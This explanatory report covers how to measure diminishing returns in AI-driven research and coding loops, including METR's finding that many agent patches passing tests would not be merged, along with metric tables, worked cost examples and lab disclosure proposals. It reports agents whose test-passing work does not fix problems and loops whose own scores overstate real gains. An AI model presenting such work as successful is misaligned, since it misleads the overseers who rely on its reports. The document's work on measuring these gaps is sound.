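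METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much reviewers catch. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were noisy. After adjustment for that noise, the rejection rate for agents' patches that had passed the automated tests was about half. Some rejections were about style, but others were for patches that didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

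The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, so the study doesn't show that half their work was beyond repair. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The study also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. If so, test scores increasingly understate the cost of a usable change, but the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

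Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that this may be true of tests taken from a project's history, because they were written to check one particular solution. A loop that uses such tests will reject good changes, so its measured cost per accepted change will be too high.

Accepted changes can also make later ones more expensive. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 coding agents 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages. At every stage the agent had to add features to its earlier code. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from first to last, while the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Dividing cost by pass rate gives a fourfold rise in the cost per passed stage.

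Some of that rise probably comes from harder features at later stages and from counting stages after a crash as failures. But the code also got worse. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, compared with 53% of 473 human projects. Asking the agents for cleaner code made the code better at the start but didn't slow its decline much.

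### Six better measures

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain per dollar | re-validated gain in a block of spending ÷ cost of the block | Fresh runs at the start and end of each block, and the full bill | One rare, large gain can hide a decline |
| Trials per accepted change | trials ÷ accepted changes | A log that includes failures | Ignores the size of gains and counts false ones |
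| Gain per doubling of spending | score after spending 2*x* − score after spending *x* | Re-validated scores at several budgets | Depends on how much earlier work counts as spending |
| Share spent on checking | (tests + re-validation + review) ÷ total spending | An itemised bill that includes staff time | Rises when model calls get cheaper |
| Transfer share | changes that help a larger model ÷ changes tried on it | The same changes tested at two or more sizes | Leaves out ideas that the small test rejected |
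| Chance that the next find is new | ideas found exactly once ÷ all finds | Several independent runs, with their finds sorted by idea | Covers only ideas this searcher can reach |

The first measure is the most useful because it can detect every kind of cost increase. The example below has three blocks of 100 trials, at $10 per trial. At the end of each block, another $200 pays for ten fresh runs of the version the block started with and ten of the version it ended with.

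| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trials per accepted change | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain by the loop's own score | 4.0% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Gain on fresh runs | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Cost of the block | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Cost per 1%, by the loop's score | $300 | $375 | $500 |
| Cost per real 1% | $400 | $600 | $1,200 |

The number of accepted changes stays the same while the cost of each 1% of real improvement triples. Measured by the loop's own scores, the cost of a 1% improvement rises by only two-thirds.

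The fresh runs need enough repeats to measure a gain this small. If scores vary by 0.5% from run to run, one run at each end of block 3 would put its gain at 1.0% plus or minus 1.4 points, a margin too wide to show whether there was any gain. Ten runs at each end cut the margin to 0.4 points. The cost per real 1% gain is then about $830 to $2,100 in block 3, well above the $350 to $470 in block 1.

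The share of compute used for checking tends to rise as gains shrink, because smaller gains take more test runs to detect. The change in this share over time matters more than its level, which can be high simply because the searcher has spare GPUs.

The transfer share is harder to find in published work. For example, Fortune (2026) reports how much Karpathy's 20 changes helped a larger model, but not how many other changes he tried on it.

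### How many ideas are left?

If several independent runs keep finding the same things, the searcher has probably found most of what it can. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking:

**chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁ / n**

Here *n* is the total number of useful changes found, counting repeats, and *f₁* is the number of ideas that have turned up exactly once. Suppose four runs from the same starting point find 24 useful changes, and 14 of the ideas appear only once. The estimated chance that the next find is new is *f₁*/*n* = 14/24, or about 58%. After ten runs there are 60 finds, and 15 ideas appear only once. The chance has fallen to 25%, so most of the money for an eleventh run would pay for ideas already found.

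This estimate can fall while each run still looks productive, because runs that start from the same program can find the same improvements again. That makes it one of the earliest signs of diminishing returns, but it requires several runs, and someone has to decide when two changes count as the same idea. Runs that share notes aren't independent, so the changes they find can't be used in the calculation.

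The formula estimates only what this searcher would find by continuing the same way. Copies of one language model tend to try similar things because they have the same training, so their estimate could fall near zero while people still had hundreds of ideas to test. The estimate also counts every idea equally, although one missing idea could be worth more than all the others.

### Logarithm, power law or ceiling?

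Forecasting returns requires knowing the shape of the curve of score against spending, as well as its current slope. If the curve is logarithmic, each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the score, and plotting the score against the logarithm of spending gives a straight line. If it is a power law, each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor, and plotting the logarithm of both gives a straight line. If the score has a ceiling, the gain from each doubling eventually shrinks towards zero.

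Early data do little to separate the three curves in the table. All three give a speed of 1.20 times the original after 100 trials and 1.30 after 400.

| Trials | Logarithm | Power law | Ceiling at 1.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 800 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| 3,200 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| 25,600 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.36 |

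At 200 trials, the curves differ by less than 1%. One more doubling beyond 400 trials reveals the ceiling if re-validation can measure speed to within about half a per cent. The logarithm and the power law stay within 2% of each other until well past 3,000 trials, but telling them apart rarely matters for the next month's budget.

The number of trials needed for the next gain distinguishes the curves sooner than the scores do. After 400 trials, all three curves give the same speed, but the next 1% improvement takes about 80 more trials on the logarithmic curve, 75 on the power law and 130 on the curve with a ceiling. A sensible test is to fit each curve to the first half of a run and see which best predicts the second half, as Wiser and colleagues did with Lenski's bacteria. This test will fail if the search later enters a new phase, as happened when fuzzers ran on libxml2 for three months.

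A plateau may also come from the method of choosing winners. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham quotes research by Bradley Brown and colleagues on repeated sampling from language models. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic checker, however, common methods of picking the correct answer stopped improving after several hundred samples. A loop in that position needs a better test, since its search is still producing good candidates.

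Cunningham also warns that one long run and several runs with different budgets can give different curves. An agent given a week may plan differently from one given a day, so a one-day result may not match the first day of a one-week run.

### Has the problem run out of improvements, or has the searcher?

A restart test gives a newer model the program on which an older one stalled. If the newer model quickly finds real gains, there were still improvements available that the older model had failed to find. If it stalls too, there may be little left to improve, or both models may be missing the same improvements.

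The older model should also get a fresh start with the same budget, because restarting sometimes helps by itself. Every gain needs to be re-validated, since two of the models METR (2026) tested on NanoGPT had only seemed to make progress.

METR describes a tradeoff in choosing which version of the program to start from. If the version is recent, the model is less likely to know the improvements that followed, but other agents are more likely to have already worked on it. Training models on the NanoGPT problem can also distort the result, and METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does so.

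The Decoder notes that METR's test left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, so repeating the test with these models could show whether they find the same gains for less money or find gains that the older models couldn't reach at any price. Cunningham cites two studies of other tasks, and they disagree slightly on this question. One attributes progress between model generations mainly to wider reach and better reliability, while the other finds that newer models also use fewer tokens.

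For a loop that edits its own agent, the comparison is between the old and new agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing on tasks not used in the updates and reporting any on which the new agent does worse.

### Cunningham's taxonomy of agent metrics

Cunningham's note sorts measures of an agent's ability by how they use two curves. The curve *s_A(x)* gives the agent's score after spending *x*, and *s_H(x)* gives a person's score for the same money. The inverse of each curve, *s⁻¹*, gives the spending needed to reach a given score.

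| Metric | How to calculate it | What it can show about returns |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | *s_A(x)* at one budget | Nothing, from a single point |
| Score at the plateau | *s_A* where the slope becomes very small | Where progress stalls, if it does |
| Spending at a fixed score | *s_A⁻¹(score)* | Whether old results are getting cheaper |
| Returns to spending | Slope of *s_A*, usually on logarithmic axes | Diminishing returns directly |
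| Spending-adjusted score | Best trade-off between score and cost | When further spending stops being worthwhile |
| Binary time horizon | Human time on tasks the agent completes half the time | Nothing about the next gain |
| Continuous time horizon | Human spending that matches the agent's score | Little, since the agent has one budget |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest budget at which the agent still matches people | When people overtake the agent |
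| Saving | Largest value of *s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x* | When to switch from agent to people |
| Relative cost | *s_H⁻¹(score) ÷ s_A⁻¹(score)* | Whether the agent's advantage shrinks at higher scores |

Most published benchmark results are scores at a single budget, so they can't show diminishing returns, even if companies release them often. Reporting the same test at four or five budgets would fix this. Several of the comparisons with people will also stop working if agents become better value at every budget, because the curves for agents and people will no longer cross, but it would still be possible to track the cost of agents relative to people.

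Cunningham deliberately doesn't recommend one metric for every situation. The slope is the obvious choice for early warning, as long as the spending includes experiments as well as model calls.

### What should the laboratories publish?

For AI research as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues identify three big unknowns: how fast efficiency is growing inside AI labs, how research spending is split between staff, data, experiments and AI agents, and how much the models themselves contribute to research. They ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, staff numbers by role and seniority, and annual research spending adjusted for changing prices.

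The division of spending matters because the growth rate of research effort is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose that computing for agents grew 100-fold in six months, roughly what OpenAI's figures suggest, while efficiency and all other inputs were growing at a rate of 3x per year. The returns to research, *r*, would be about 0.93 if agents averaged 1% of spending over that period but only about 0.58 if they averaged 10%, and an outsider can't tell which is right.

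Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a laboratory could randomly give some teams more people and others more computing, then compare their progress. A cheaper experiment would vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their guesses would be rough, but the evidence on whether researchers can substitute for experiments is so poor that even rough guesses would help.

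*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research and of the consequences. Several would help reveal rising costs. Time-tracking software could show how many hours researchers spend checking AI's work. Laboratories could trace later defects to AI-written code and record how carefully someone had reviewed it. The share of research spending that goes to computing would show how quickly machines are replacing labour, though it could also rise because experiments are getting bigger.

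Companies have started to report some of these measurements. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has published figures on staff productivity, the role of AI in development and the resources used. OpenAI has published figures on the speed of experiments and how often people have to step in. Neither company has said at what level of any measure it would limit automation.

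### Which measures lead and which lag?

The chance that the next find is new should usually fall first, since runs can start to repeat each other while each still makes progress. The cost per real 1% gain should rise next, and a laboratory that re-validates its gains every week could see the rise within a few weeks. The share of spending that goes to checking may rise at about the same time. The best-so-far curve flattens later, after the laboratory has paid for many poor trials.

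The transfer share could show diminishing returns even earlier at a laboratory that tests on small models first. If changes found on small models stop helping larger ones, the cost per accepted change will rise for the larger models while the small-model loop still looks productive. How soon the laboratory notices depends on how often it runs larger tests.

Public measures are the last to show diminishing returns. METR describes trends in model capabilities as a lagging metric, because they appear only after a company has put the research into a finished model. Yearly estimates of efficiency and of *r* take longer still, and growing budgets can hide rising costs in both. Chan and colleagues call tests of AI's research skills a leading indicator of automation, but these tests may not reveal diminishing returns, because a model can do well on them while the next improvement becomes more expensive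 to find.
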